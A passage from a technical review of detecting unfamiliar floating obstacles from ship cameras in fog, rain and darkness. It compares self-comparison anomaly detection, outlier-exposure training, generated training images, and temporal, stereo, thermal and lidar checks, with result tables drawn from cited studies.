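recorded difference = t × (0.3 − 0.2)

Fog also weakens the ripples on the water by the factor t. If the software divides the difference by the water's usual variation, t cancels as well, until the ripples become fainter than the camera's noise. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 0.02 for the ripples and 0.005 for the noise.

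| Visibility | Hull against the water beside it | Plain water against clear-weather photographs of water |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 4.9 | 0 |
| 10 km | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 km | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| 1 km | 1.0 | 23.1 |

Compared with clear-weather photographs, plain water at a visibility of 10 km already looks more unusual than the hull does in clear air. If the hull is compared with the water beside it instead, it still stands out at a visibility of 2 km and fades only at 1 km, when the fog has nearly hidden it. The patches of hull and water must be at similar distances from the camera, because fog brightens distant water more than near water.

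The best test of this idea in bad weather used images of roads. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) removed one square of road at a time and had a network fill the gap from its surroundings. This usually erased any obstacle there, so a second network could find it by comparing the original image with the filled one. Average precision for obstacle pixels fell from 85.4 in daylight to 54.6 in snowfall. For another network, trained on examples of outliers, it fell from 70.8 to 0.7.

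That advantage is large, but the snow test had only 55 frames, and snowflakes still caused false detections. The comparison with the surroundings may not explain all of the advantage. In daylight, the full method scored 84.7, and the second network still scored 81.9 when it received two copies of the original image. Simply subtracting the filled image from the original scored only 15.3, because road markings and texture also produced differences.

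Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to factory inspection in *Exploring Intrinsic Normal Prototypes within a Single Image for Universal Anomaly Detection*, building reference patterns from the normal parts of each image under test. On three collections of product photographs, their AUROC for finding defective items was 99.7%, 98.9% and 90.5%, compared with 99.6%, 98.7% and 89.3% for the best earlier method. Factories usually control their lighting, so the photographs probably had little weather-like variation to cancel.

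### Removing what repeats

In *Reducing Anomaly Detection in Images to Detection in Noise*, Davy, Ehret and colleagues (2018) assumed that anything that repeats within an image is normal. Their method rebuilds each patch from similar patches elsewhere in the image and subtracts the result from the original. The remainder should contain only noise and anomalies.

Venkatrayappa, Desolneux and colleagues, in *Unidentified Floating Object Detection in Maritime Environment*, adapted this for ship cameras in 2022. Their method needs no training photographs of objects and works in four steps:

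1. It learns a dictionary of 128 small patterns from patches of the current frame.
2. It rebuilds every patch by combining a few of these patterns, which reproduces most of the sea and sky.
3. It subtracts the rebuilt frame from the original.
4. It tests the remainder for values too extreme to be noise, then draws boxes around them.

The test in the last step uses the number of false alarms, or NFA:

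NFA = N·P(U ≥ u)

Here u is the value measured at one point of the remainder, U is a random value from the noise model, and N is the number of tests. The NFA is the expected number of values at least as extreme as u in a frame of pure noise. Before computing the NFA, the method rescales the remainder so that, under the noise model, each value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

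For example, each frame in the container video is 640 × 352 pixels. The method repeats its tests at four image sizes. If each size has half the width and height of the one before, the four images contain 299,200 pixels in total. Three colour channels and three amounts of smoothing give nine tests per pixel, so N is about 2.7 million.

| Measured value u | P(U ≥ u) | NFA | Flagged at the strict setting (0.01)? | Flagged at the loose setting (100)? |
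|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 3,600 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.77 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | 0.003 | Yes | Yes |

A value of 3 would be unusual in a single test, but pure noise would produce thousands of them in this frame. For this reason, Ehret, Davy and colleagues (2018) recommend the NFA over a fixed probability per pixel in *Image Anomalies*. At the strict setting, pure noise should cause at most one false detection per hundred frames on average. This holds even if neighbouring pixels are correlated, because expected counts add up whether or not the tests are independent.

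### Results on seven videos

Venkatrayappa's team tested the method on seven short videos, most of them from YouTube, with about 2,000 frames in total. The table shows the share of objects the method found and the share of its detections that were false.

| Video | Strict: found | Strict: false | Loose: found | Loose: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship wreckage | 70% | 8% | 85% | 12% |
| Floating containers | 81% | 3% | 93% | 1% |
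| Debris of varying size | 55% | 14% | 69% | 37% |
| Floating space capsule | 89% | 17% | 92% | 20% |
| Large ships | 53% | 7% | 51% | 19% |
| Rain and wind | 79% | 31% | 99% | 51% |
| Small, distant objects; severe camera motion | 65% | 46% | 87% | 54% |

The researchers compared these results with two methods that look for eye-catching regions and two that model the background over time. Under severe camera motion, between 72% and 93% of those methods' detections were false. But in rain, one of the methods that look for eye-catching regions found 97% of objects with 40% false detections, about as good a compromise as either setting above. Venkatrayappa and colleagues acknowledge that most modern detectors trained on labelled images outperform their method.

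None of the videos is labelled as foggy or dark, so the test provides little evidence on the main advantage of self-comparison at sea. Containers were also in view for much of their video, and the many correct detections helped keep the share of false ones low. *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the counts for a similar test. At the strict setting, the method produced 751 correct detections and 10 false ones in 300 frames of the container video. If the same rate held on an empty sea, a camera checking one frame a second would produce 120 false detections an hour.

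Speed is another obstacle to using the method on a ship. The method took 3 seconds per frame of the container video on a laptop, and 28 seconds for a 1920 × 1080 frame. The 2020 version aimed to warn of objects at least 500 to 750 metres away. A ship at 10 knots covers 500 metres in 97 seconds, enough time to process only three of the larger frames. The researchers suggest saving time by learning a new dictionary only occasionally, but the method would then compare each frame with an earlier one, so a sudden squall might cause false detections until the next update.

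### Why the false-alarm limit fails at sea

The stated limit of 0.01 false detections per frame depends on the noise model. In the 2020 test, the strict setting produced 0.03 to 1.1 false boxes per frame, depending on the video. This was roughly 3 to 110 times the limit, even after the software merged overlapping boxes and discarded those without distinctive corners or texture.

The model fails in waves and rain because they leave structure in the remainder, more in some parts of the frame than in others. Suppose breaking waves cover a tenth of the container frame and the remainder there has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The strict threshold, about 5.8, is then only 2.9 local standard deviations from the mean. Those waves alone would produce around 520 extreme values, where the model predicts 0.01 for the entire frame. Merging would group these values into fewer boxes, but the NFA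 would no longer predict the number of boxes.

Developers could still use the NFA as an ordinary score and set its threshold from false detections measured on their own video. They would need separate thresholds for calm water, rough seas and rain, so they would again have to switch between them as the weather changes.

### Comparing with an empty river

A more practical reference might be the same waterway on a day without obstacles. Cvenkel, Ivanovska and colleagues tried this on the Ljubljanica river in Slovenia in *Multi-Modal Obstacle Avoidance in USVs via Anomaly Detection and Cascaded Datasets* (2023). They trained two anomaly detectors on 600 obstacle-free colour images from June, then set the alert thresholds with 32 labelled images that contained obstacles. They tested the detectors on other images from June and on images taken in much worse weather in September.

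PaDiM, the first detector, describes normal image features with a multivariate normal distribution. CS-Flow, the second, uses a normalising flow, like the road-driving monitor described earlier. The researchers compared both with WaSR, the maritime segmentation network, which was trained on about 1,320 images with every pixel labelled. The table covers only the water, whose edge the researchers traced by hand.

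| Method | June: obstacles missed | June: false detections | June: F1 | September: obstacles missed | September: false detections | September: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 31% | 270 | 69.4 | 98% | 40 | 4.6 |
| CS-Flow | 1% | 1,438 | 54.7 | 35% | 1,069 | 55.5 |
| WaSR | 0.2% | 0 | 99.9 | 9% | 1,381 | 65.4 |

PaDiM detected only 38 of the 1,567 obstacles in September. The change in weather made it miss obstacles rather than raise more false alarms. The September test used the June threshold, so a new threshold might have detected some of the missed obstacles.

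CS-Flow's share of missed obstacles rose from 1% to 35%, but its F1 hardly changed because it also made fewer false detections. WaSR did better on both dates, although its September F1 depended on how the researchers marked the water's edge. That F1 was 90.1 when they used a straight line instead.

The method is appealing because an operator can collect obstacle-free images on one trip without labelling them. But as Cvenkel and colleagues point out, the images must represent the conditions in which the boat will operate. Adding a few trips in rain and poor light would therefore be sensible. This is feasible for a boat that patrols one river, but a ship on ocean routes could hardly collect such images everywhere it sails.

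### Harbours, dark objects and foam

Methods that learn the background from the image being tested assume that anomalies are small and rare in it. This assumption fails in a crowded harbour, where hulls, masts and piers fill much of the frame. The dictionary can learn to reproduce them and may then remove an unfamiliar workboat that resembles them. This may also be why the floating-object method found only about half of the large ships, fewer than either eye-catching-region method. Davy's team reduced the risk by rebuilding each patch only from patches some distance away, but that does not help if similar boats lie all around the harbour.

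Kristan and colleagues handled shores by fitting three regions to each frame: water, sky and a middle band that can contain land, haze or parked boats. Pixels in the water that do not match it count as obstacles. The method ran at over 70 frames a second and did not need a straight horizon, unlike earlier methods that failed in marinas. However, if the method assigns a boat to the middle band, the boat no longer stands out as a separate object.

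Restricting the search to the water can also cause a detector to miss objects. In one of the road tests by Lis and colleagues, the false-positive rate at 95% detection rose from 1% to 99% when a network, instead of a person, marked the drivable area. The network had left some obstacles outside the area, so the obstacle detector never examined them. The researchers argue that missing these obstacles is safe because the car would not drive there. That argument is weaker at sea, where a boat that the software has labelled as part of the shore can move into the ship's path.

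Self-comparison fails on objects that look like the surrounding water, such as a dark container floating just below the surface. Foam causes the opposite problem because it differs from the water but is not an obstacle. A single whitecap is rare within its frame, so the method may flag it. When whitecaps are everywhere, the dictionary can learn them, but it may then remove a white buoy too. Strong sun glint caused similar false detections, which the researchers list as a limitation.

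### Is the obstacle of a new kind?

The floating-object method treats every floating thing as an obstacle without trying to name it, so a ferry and a drifting container can trigger the same alert. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) show in *Finding Dino* how much easier this is than recognising a new kind of object. Their system, PROWL, compares image features with stored examples of listed classes. For maritime images, they listed only sea and sky and counted everything else as unknown. PROWL reached an F1 of 76, or 84 when another network first outlined the objects.

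The railway test of PROWL used a list of six classes, including people and trains, and images with unfamiliar objects painted in. Without the outlines, F1 was only 14 because PROWL also flagged plants and buildings, which were not on the list. With the outlines, F1 rose to 90. The maritime score therefore shows that PROWL can find obstacles, but not that it can distinguish a container from a ferry.

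Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2025) attempt both tasks for coastal defence in *MarUCOD*. Their system first runs a detector with a low confidence threshold so that it picks up anything resembling an object. A segmentation network then removes detections on land. Finally, the system separates known from unknown objects with bisecting K-means, which groups similar items by repeatedly splitting a cluster in two. The abstract reports a high detection rate, minimal false positives and better results than the baselines, but it gives no figures and does not identify the baselines or test images. It therefore does not show how well the system separates known from unknown objects, or whether it can do so in fog.

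The land-removal step is becoming easier to build. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) notes that recent foundation models can separate regions such as water, sky and land without training for the task, and can run in real time on small onboard computers. The last step, deciding whether an object is known, is harder because it requires comparing the object with known examples. If those examples come from clear weather, a fishing boat in fog can still look new, even when comparing it with the surrounding sea has helped the ship find it.

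Often the ship can act without knowing what an object is. If it has room to steer clear, it should avoid a container, a whale and an unlit boat alike. The kind of object matters more when the ship has to predict how the object will move or decide whether to approach it. A person in the water needs rescue, and a vessel under power may change course. If the software mistakes a drifting container for a cargo ship, it might hold the ship's course and wait for the container to give way.

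## Can training teach a network to ignore weather and still notice new objects?

On road images, a network can learn to do both fairly well if its training images contain unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar objects together. Training for only one often makes the network worse at the other.

### Why do the two aims conflict?

Domain generalisation is training meant to keep a network accurate in conditions it has not seen. Developers typically change the colours, contrast or sharpness of the training images but keep the labels the same, so the network learns to ignore those changes. Outlier exposure instead teaches the network to react to differences by training it to be unsure about things outside its classes.

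Suppose a network has only two features, one for contrast and one for shape. The numbers measure how much each object differs from an ordinary boat.

| Object | Contrast | Shape | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat, clear day | 0 | 0 | Familiar |
| Container, cut from a hazy photograph | 3 | 3 | New |
| Fishing boat, fog | 3 | 0 | Familiar |

If the training set has only the clear-day boat and the container, contrast separates them as well as shape does. A network that learns to use contrast will report the boat in fog as new. If the training set also includes foggy boats, only shape separates the boats from the container. Robustness training can also make the network miss the container if developers distort the images so heavily that it learns to discount shape.

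Li and colleagues measured the harm from outlier exposure with two small ResNet-18 classifiers. They trained one on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and the other on CIFAR-10 plus a separate collection of outlier photographs. The second classifier's training minimised this loss:

loss = average of −log p(correct class) over familiar images + α × average of −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ over outliers

Here K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the outlier part. That part is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, which is 10% for ten classes.

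Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by over 10%. It also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary test images, and it did not help detect handwritten digits, probably because they look unlike the outlier photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose deliberately between generalising to changed images and detecting them. A ship's camera needs to recognise boats in fog and also detect containers, so its developers cannot simply give up either aim.

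### Generating new weather and new objects together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, tried to train one segmentation network for road scenes to ignore changes such as weather and still detect new objects. They found that existing robustness training handled changes to the whole image, such as weather, better than changes to single objects. Networks trained this way still flagged cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes as new objects. The researchers therefore generated training images in which the weather, the familiar objects and the new objects varied.

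They started from the label maps of Cityscapes, which mark each pixel as road, car, building and so on, and worked in three steps:

1. They pasted the outline of an object from outside the Cityscapes classes onto a label map.
2. A diffusion model drew a complete image to fit the map. A text prompt named the object and specified one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night.
3. Software discarded the image if the object was missing or looked like a known class.

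The model generates the object and its surroundings in one pass, so their lighting and edges should match better than when someone pastes in a piece of another photograph.

The filter in the last step uses the uncertainty of an existing segmentation network to recognise failures, so it may also remove correctly drawn objects that this network mistakes for known classes. Those are the hardest objects to detect. At sea, such a filter might keep the containers but discard an unfamiliar workboat that resembles a fishing boat.

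### The loss function

The method scores each pixel with an adjustable version of the energy score. With the sign chosen so that a higher value means less familiar, the score is

u = −log Σ_c exp(f · W_c)

where f is the pixel's list of features and W_c is a list of weights for class c. These weights start as copies of the ones the network uses to name classes, so u starts as the ordinary energy score. Training then adjusts the copies separately. The network can therefore learn to give a new object a high u without having to spread its class probabilities evenly, as Li and colleagues' loss required.

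The loss compares the scores of three groups of pixels. "New" pixels belong to objects outside the known classes, "original" pixels show known classes in the Cityscapes photographs, and "altered" pixels show known classes in the generated images.

L = Σ max(λ₁ − (u_new − u_original), 0)
 + Σ max(λ₂ − (u_new − u_altered), 0)
 + Σ max(λ₃ + (u_altered − u_original), 0)

Each λ is a margin the researchers set beforehand. The table shows the effect of each line, with an example that uses their margins of 10, 5 and 5. The example's scores are invented: 8 for a new pixel, 4 for an altered one and 0 for an original one.

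| Pixels compared | Effect of training | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| New and original | Pushes new objects above known classes in ordinary images | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| New and altered | Pushes new objects above known classes in changed conditions | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Altered and original | Pulls the score of known classes in changed conditions back down | 5 + 4 = 9 |

The last comparison uses only an original image and its altered version. Gao and colleagues say it is meant to make the two scores similar, but their formula, with a positive λ₃, penalizes the network until the altered pixel scores λ₃ below the original. The exact margins seem to matter little. When the researchers made all three ten times smaller or larger, average precision (AP) on one validation set stayed between 93.8 and 95.7.

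The researchers train in two stages because training everything at once gave worse detection. They first freeze the network and train only the copied weights, then fine-tune some of the network as well, adding the usual classification loss. In the generated images, they ignore the 20% of pixels with the highest classification loss, because the image there often doesn't match the label map.

### Results in bad weather

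The main test, ACDC-POC, has 200 road images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with new objects painted in by an image generator. MUAD is fully computer-rendered, and both the conditions and the look of familiar objects change in its 240 test images. In the table, AP and FPR95 refer to new objects, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) refers to known classes.

| Training | ACDC-POC: AP | FPR95 | mIoU | MUAD: AP | FPR95 | mIoU |
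|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Simple augmentation | 2.1 | 72.8 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| RPL, a strong outlier method | 77.8 | 1.2 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| Outliers and simple augmentation | 80.7 | 1.3 | 46.8 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Joint method | 82.4 | 1.0 | 54.1 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

Results on ACDC-POC show the conflict clearly. Simple augmentation, which changes properties such as colour, blur and contrast, improved mIoU by 1.7 points but worsened FPR95 by 17 points. RPL greatly improved detection and lowered mIoU by only half a point. That loss is much smaller than in Li and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because RPL trains only a small block added to the network.

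Most of the improvement in detection came simply from training on outliers. Combining outliers with simple augmentation already gave an AP of 80.7, so the joint method added less than two points. It helped more with the known classes, where its mIoU was over seven points higher than that of every outlier method using the same type of network. The generated images probably account for most of this gain. Removing or replacing parts of the training method while keeping those images left mIoU between 53.2 and 54.3 but lowered AP to between 75.7 and 78.0.

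The benefit also depended on the weather. At night, the joint method raised mIoU from RPL's 24.4 to 35.4. In fog, it raised AP only from 88.3 to 89.7, and mIoU fell from 71.2 to 69.1. With Mask2Former, a newer type of network, the joint method reached an AP of 90.5 in fog, compared with 83.9 for an earlier outlier method, and its mIoU was 2.4 points higher.

An FPR95 of 1.0 may still be too high for a lookout. In a frame with one million familiar pixels, about 10,000 would be falsely flagged, enough to cover 65 of the 154-pixel buoys mentioned earlier. The flagged pixels would probably form fewer, larger patches, but each patch could still raise an alert.

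### Does the training transfer?

Image generators produced both the joint method's training images and the new objects in ACDC-POC, so the network might have learned to recognise traces of the generator. One comparison suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Gao and colleagues trained another detector on objects painted in by the same method as the test objects, and its AP was at most 74.5, compared with 73.8 using cut-and-pasted photographs and 86.2 using the joint method's images. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs, the joint method had a modest lead over RPL, with an AP of 74.6 compared with 71.6.

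The results on MUAD give more reason for caution. The joint method still had the best AP and FPR95 among networks of the same type, but the share of familiar pixels it flagged as new was nearly 19 times as large as on ACDC-POC. Its AP was also lower than on ACDC-POC, but that difference is harder to interpret because AP depends partly on how rare the new pixels are.

The network also segmented the known classes badly on MUAD, with an mIoU of 31.3. It apparently learned to ignore the kinds of change the generator produced, which did not fully prepare it for scenes with a different overall look. For a ship, good results in rendered fog would therefore not guarantee good results in real fog, or on another coast with another camera.

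### Newer road datasets

*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,230 generated road images with 93 types of new object, under six weather and light conditions. Training on these images modestly improved four existing detectors in most tests. On RoadAnomaly, for example, the FPR95 of one detector, RPL, fell from 17.8 to 14.3. Eight of the 48 results got slightly worse, including at least one on each of the four test sets.

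One comparison tested whether variety helped by using training sets of equal size. On a test with larger objects, RPL's FPR95 was 7.2 with its original training data, 6.9 with generated images of clear city streets, and 6.0 with all the weather and scene types. The last set added new scenes as well as weather, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weather. The tests also didn't measure how well the detectors labelled known classes, so they can't show whether better detection made that labelling worse.

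ClimaOoD's generated bad weather raised the tested networks' FPR95 by only 0.4 to 2 points. Generated weather may be milder than real weather, since real snowfall worsened the results of the road-obstacle detectors in the last section far more.

Results on ISSU, a road benchmark from 2025, show how much detection can depend on the source of the training images. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors trained on ISSU's own images with the same detectors trained on Cityscapes. The table gives their FPR95 for obstacles in ISSU's single images.

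| Detector | Feature network | Trained on ISSU | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | Trained for road scenes | 1.2 | 90.8 |
| RbA | Trained for road scenes | 1.7 | 68.9 |
| PixOOD | General, frozen | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| SAFe | General, frozen | 1.5 | 1.7 |

When trained on Cityscapes, UNO went from the best result to nearly the worst. Its AP fell less sharply, from 94.0 to 66.3, so it still ranked many obstacle pixels highly, but it gave at least 5% of them scores typical of ordinary road scenes. Switching datasets changes the places, cameras and scenery together, so it is more like moving a ship to a new coast than like fog coming in.

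SAFe takes its features from DINOv3, a large general-purpose network, which it leaves unchanged. It uses normalising flows to learn how the features of each known class are distributed. It trains without outliers, so it cannot learn the traces left by pasting or generating artificial ones. Another network then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the novelty score over each segment.

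The stable features made SAFe worse at recognising known classes. After Cityscapes training, its mIoU on ISSU's test with larger unusual objects was 52.7, compared with 68.1 for UNO. A developer could avoid some of this loss by using one network to name ships and another to look for new objects.

SAFe is slow, taking 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, although a ship at 10 knots covers only about 40 metres in that time. It also lowers the score of any region that a text-guided network recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. Developers would have to change this list for use at sea. Adding "water" could be dangerous, because the network might include a half-submerged container in the water region, and the lower score could then suppress the alert.

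*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on real objects in real weather. It contains 12,661 frames recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions, with objects such as boxes, chairs and ladders on or beside the road. The benchmark scores laser-scanner points rather than camera pixels, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above. It doesn't test joint training either, because none of the methods were trained on outliers.

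The best method, LIDO, had an FPR95 of 32.7. Its mIoU for known classes was 58.4 in the familiar validation scenes but 41.0 in the test scenes, which contained unknown objects and came from different places. Yan and colleagues then set a threshold to catch 95% of unknown points in a separate set of scenes. Applying it to the test scenes lowered the known-class score further, to 23.0, because the system rejected many familiar points as unknown. So even with real objects and weather, catching most unknown objects can make a system much worse at recognising familiar ones.

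### What would a ship's training set need?

Developers should first check whether they need outlier training. If a segmentation network labels only water, sky and obstacles, they can add pictures of containers to the "obstacle" class and train in the usual way. Joint training is more useful when a system must recognise several types of ship and also report objects outside its list of classes.

Ward and colleagues used a game engine on a laptop to render 100,000 ship images an hour, with five weather conditions and five sea states. They trained a network on these images to classify the danger of collision into four categories from a ship's heading. It misclassified 3% of the rendered images but 70% of real photographs, where guessing would give an error of about 75%. Further training on 250 real photographs cut that error to 36.5%. This older work included no unknown objects, but the size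 of the gap between rendered and real images suggests that developers should train on a mix of both.

Diffusion models may produce more realistic images, but Gao and colleagues found that theirs tended to fail on distant scenes and small objects. A ship's lookout system needs to detect many objects while they are still small and distant, so developers may need a renderer that calculates each object's size and contrast.

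When developers paste objects into foggy training images, they should place the object first and then add the right amount of fog for its distance. By the haze equation, a dark object 1 km away should differ from the fog in brightness by only 0.13 when visibility is 2 km. If developers add the fog first, the difference stays at 0.6. The network could then learn that anything sharp in fog is new, and miss a real container that has faded like everything around it.

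An object's waterline shows how far away it is, and so how large it should look. Suppose a camera 10 metres above calm water takes images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. A 12-metre container seen side-on should then have these measurements:

| Distance | Waterline below the horizon | Width of container |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 67 pixels | 80 pixels |
| 500 m | 33 pixels | 40 pixels |
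| 1 km | 17 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 2 km | 8 pixels | 10 pixels |

If a pasted container breaks this relation, the network may learn to spot the error instead of the object. Liu and colleagues used a similar perspective rule to build ClimaOoD, and removing it made their images less like real ones by every measure they used.

Waves should also cover parts of the container's lower edge, and some should completely hide a container that floats low. On calm water, the container needs an upside-down reflection, which should break up as the wind rises. The same wind speed should control the waves, foam and sun glitter throughout the image. The training set should include many images with glitter and whitecaps but no new objects, so that the network learns to treat both as familiar.

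Training on pasted objects can teach a network to detect the pasting. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, training on cut-and-pasted objects gave the best AP, 90.5, on a test whose objects were also cut and pasted. Training on the joint method's images gave 85.7 on that test but scored higher on all five other tests. Developers could guard against this by pasting known ships into scenes in the same way as new objects, so that traces of pasting no longer indicate novelty. They could also paste patches of plain water onto water and check whether the network flags them, which would show that it is reacting to the patches' edges.

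For large objects, varied conditions may matter more than perfect blending. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of making training images by testing Mask2Former on RoadAnomaly. Images with new objects but no new conditions gave an AP of 83.7. Adding separate images with new conditions raised it to 87.6, and combining both changes in the same image raised it to 89.1. Drawing everything in one pass, which should leave fewer traces of blending, added only another 1.1 points. But the unusual objects in RoadAnomaly cover almost 10% of the pixels. A container 1 km away is only 20 pixels wide, so edges make up a much larger share of its image, and poor blending could do more harm.

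## What do motion, other sensors and charts add?

A real object usually persists from one moment to the next, occupies one place in the world, and gives off heat or reflects laser light or radar waves. A weather or light effect usually lacks at least one of these properties. Comparing a patch with the rest of its frame cannot test for any of them, because it uses a single image from a single camera. The table shows the expected results for some things that can appear as a small patch on the water.

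| Patch in the image | Lasts several seconds? | Same place for two cameras? | Returns radar energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting container | Yes, though waves may briefly hide it | Yes | Usually |
| Sun glint | No | No | No |
| Whitecap | Sometimes | Yes | Often |
| Reflection of a boat | Yes, but it wobbles | Yes, but apparently below the surface | No |
| Drop on the lens | Yes | No | No |

These tests can show that an object is there but not whether it is of a new kind, because a fishing boat passes them just as a container does. Nautical charts and radio broadcasts from ships can help show whether an object is new, because they identify some of the familiar ones.

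### Using recent frames

Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, added recent frames to WaSR, the maritime segmentation network described earlier. A boat's reflection stretches and breaks up as the water moves, while the boat keeps its shape. Their network, WaSR-T, learns this difference in four steps:

1. It turns the current frame and each of the five frames before it into a grid of features.
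2. A three-dimensional convolution combines each 3 × 3 patch of the grid across all six frames, which captures how the patch changes.
3. The network joins the result to the features of the current frame.
4. It labels each pixel of the current frame as water, sky or obstacle.

At about 10 frames a second, the five earlier frames cover only half a second, and a whitecap can easily last longer than that. WaSR-T therefore responds to how a patch moves rather than how long it lasts.

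On a benchmark of about 100 video sequences, the paper reports 41% fewer false detections overall than single-frame methods, and over 53% fewer within 15 metres of the boat. The counts in its comparison with WaSR differ slightly, with false detections falling from 2,492 to 1,540 (38%) and those near the boat from 629 to 261 (59%). The number of obstacles correctly detected hardly changed. Averaging the features over the six frames reduced false detections near the boat only to 474, so much of the benefit came from learning patterns of movement.

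WaSR-T still failed on very calm water, where reflections don't wobble, and on thin objects and small objects hidden in reflections. It might also miss a container floating so low that waves keep washing over it, since the container's appearance would change much as the water's does.

Later networks have improved on WaSR-T without using earlier frames. According to Muhovič and Perš, general networks that segment single images now significantly outperform both specialised maritime networks and those that use several frames. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) still listed tiny objects and unfamiliar reflections as open problems. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best single-image entry scored an F1 of 84.7 on LaRS, up from the previous winner's 79.9. The runner-up did best in heavy reflections,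 sun glitter, rain, fog and darkness. About 18% of the winner's detections were still false. These results come from a different test, so they do not show how many false detections the newer networks would make on WaSR-T's videos, or whether earlier frames would help them too.

### Filtering out reflections

A filter can also remove reflections after detection. Yalcin and Ekenel, whose paired photographs showed how much reflections harm detectors, built one that uses the detector's own boxes. It maps the detector's confidence by adding up, at each pixel, the confidence values of the boxes that cover that pixel. It then slides each box upwards on the map. If the average value inside the box rises, the filter deletes the box as a reflection, because a real boat normally lies just above its reflection and has higher values on the map.

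With the Co-DETR detector, the filter reduced false boxes from 14,120 to 9,228 (34.6%) and correct ones from 483 to 475 (1.65%). About 60 false boxes per photograph remained, because these totals include boxes of very low confidence. Keeping only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3 left 344 false boxes and 428 correct ones. The filter therefore removes far fewer correct boxes than a confidence threshold does, but it leaves far too many false ones for its output to be used as alerts.

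Most of the boats that the filter wrongly deleted were in crowded marinas. The filter could also wrongly delete a novel object floating in front of a ship. Suppose a detector labels a ferry as a boat with high confidence, and a container in front of it as a boat with low confidence. The container appears just below the ferry in the image, where a reflection would appear, so the filter might delete it.

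### Checking with a second camera

Two cameras a short distance apart record different sun glints, because each glint reflects sunlight in a particular direction. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (Bovcon, Mandeljc and colleagues, 2018) used this difference to check detections from a small uncrewed boat. A motion sensor measured the boat's roll and pitch, which the software used to estimate where the horizon would appear. The software then searched for obstacles separately in the left and right images.

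Because of geometry, an object in the left image can appear only along a single line in the right image. The software searched near that line for a detection that looked almost the same. If it found none, it compared the pixels in the surrounding area directly, and it discarded the left-image detection if that failed too. The table gives the results on 11,675 frames from the coast of Slovenia. Some videos contained both glitter and reflections.

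| Videos | False detections before check | After | Correct detections before check | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,708 | 82 | 682 | 617 |
| With sun glitter | 975 | 14 | 137 | 136 |
| With reflections of the surroundings | 1,027 | 74 | 592 | 527 |

The check removed almost 99% of the false detections caused by glitter, along with one correct detection. Over all the videos, it removed 95% of the false detections but also nearly 10% of the correct ones. In one case, it removed a buoy that looked very small because it was far away. A few pixels of noise can spoil the match between two tiny patches, so the check could also remove a distant container. It also missed some false detections of foam, because foam looks the same in both cameras' images.

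A safer design might keep a rejected detection on a watch list instead of deleting it. A real object grows in the image as the ship approaches, so the two cameras' detections should eventually match. Waiting for a match would matter less for a slow boat like this one, with a top speed of 2.5 metres a second, than for a cargo ship that needs a long distance to turn.

The motion sensor raised a single camera's correct detections from 264 to 682, but also raised its false detections from 1,156 to 1,708. During sudden movements, the sensor's readings lagged behind the boat's true tilt, so the software put the horizon in the wrong place.

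### Seeing at night with heat and lasers

MULTIAQUA, the 2025 collection whose colour images showed the damage done by darkness, also contains data from other sensors. Muhovič and Perš fitted a boat with colour, thermal, near-infrared and polarisation cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They published 3,293 labelled frames from six outings on a river, a lake and the Adriatic coast, none of them in rain or snow.

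For the night test described earlier, the researchers trained networks only on daytime frames. This approach suits ships, because developers can rarely collect and label enough images in dangerous conditions. Adding thermal and lidar data was not enough, because the colour images were so informative by day that the network learned to rely on them. The researchers therefore passed each training example through the network twice, the second time with the colour image blanked out. They also gave the colour data and the other data separate outputs during training, so that each had to be useful alone.

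The table gives the results for one network, CMNeXt, as intersection over union. The last column covers moving obstacles such as boats, buoys and swimmers.

| Data and training | All classes, day | All classes, night | Moving obstacles, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
| Colour, thermal and lidar; ordinary training | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| The same, with colour blanked on a second pass | 93.0 | 72.2 | 32.7 |
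| The same, with separate outputs as well | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 |

With ordinary training, the extra sensors did not help with moving obstacles. Blanking out the colour image during training tripled the score on moving obstacles and also improved the daytime results, although colour alone still did slightly better by day. When the researchers removed the colour images from the night test, the final network scored 38.1 on moving obstacles, slightly better than with them. It scored 17.5 with only thermal images and 21.9 with only lidar, so the two sensors evidently provided different information about obstacles.

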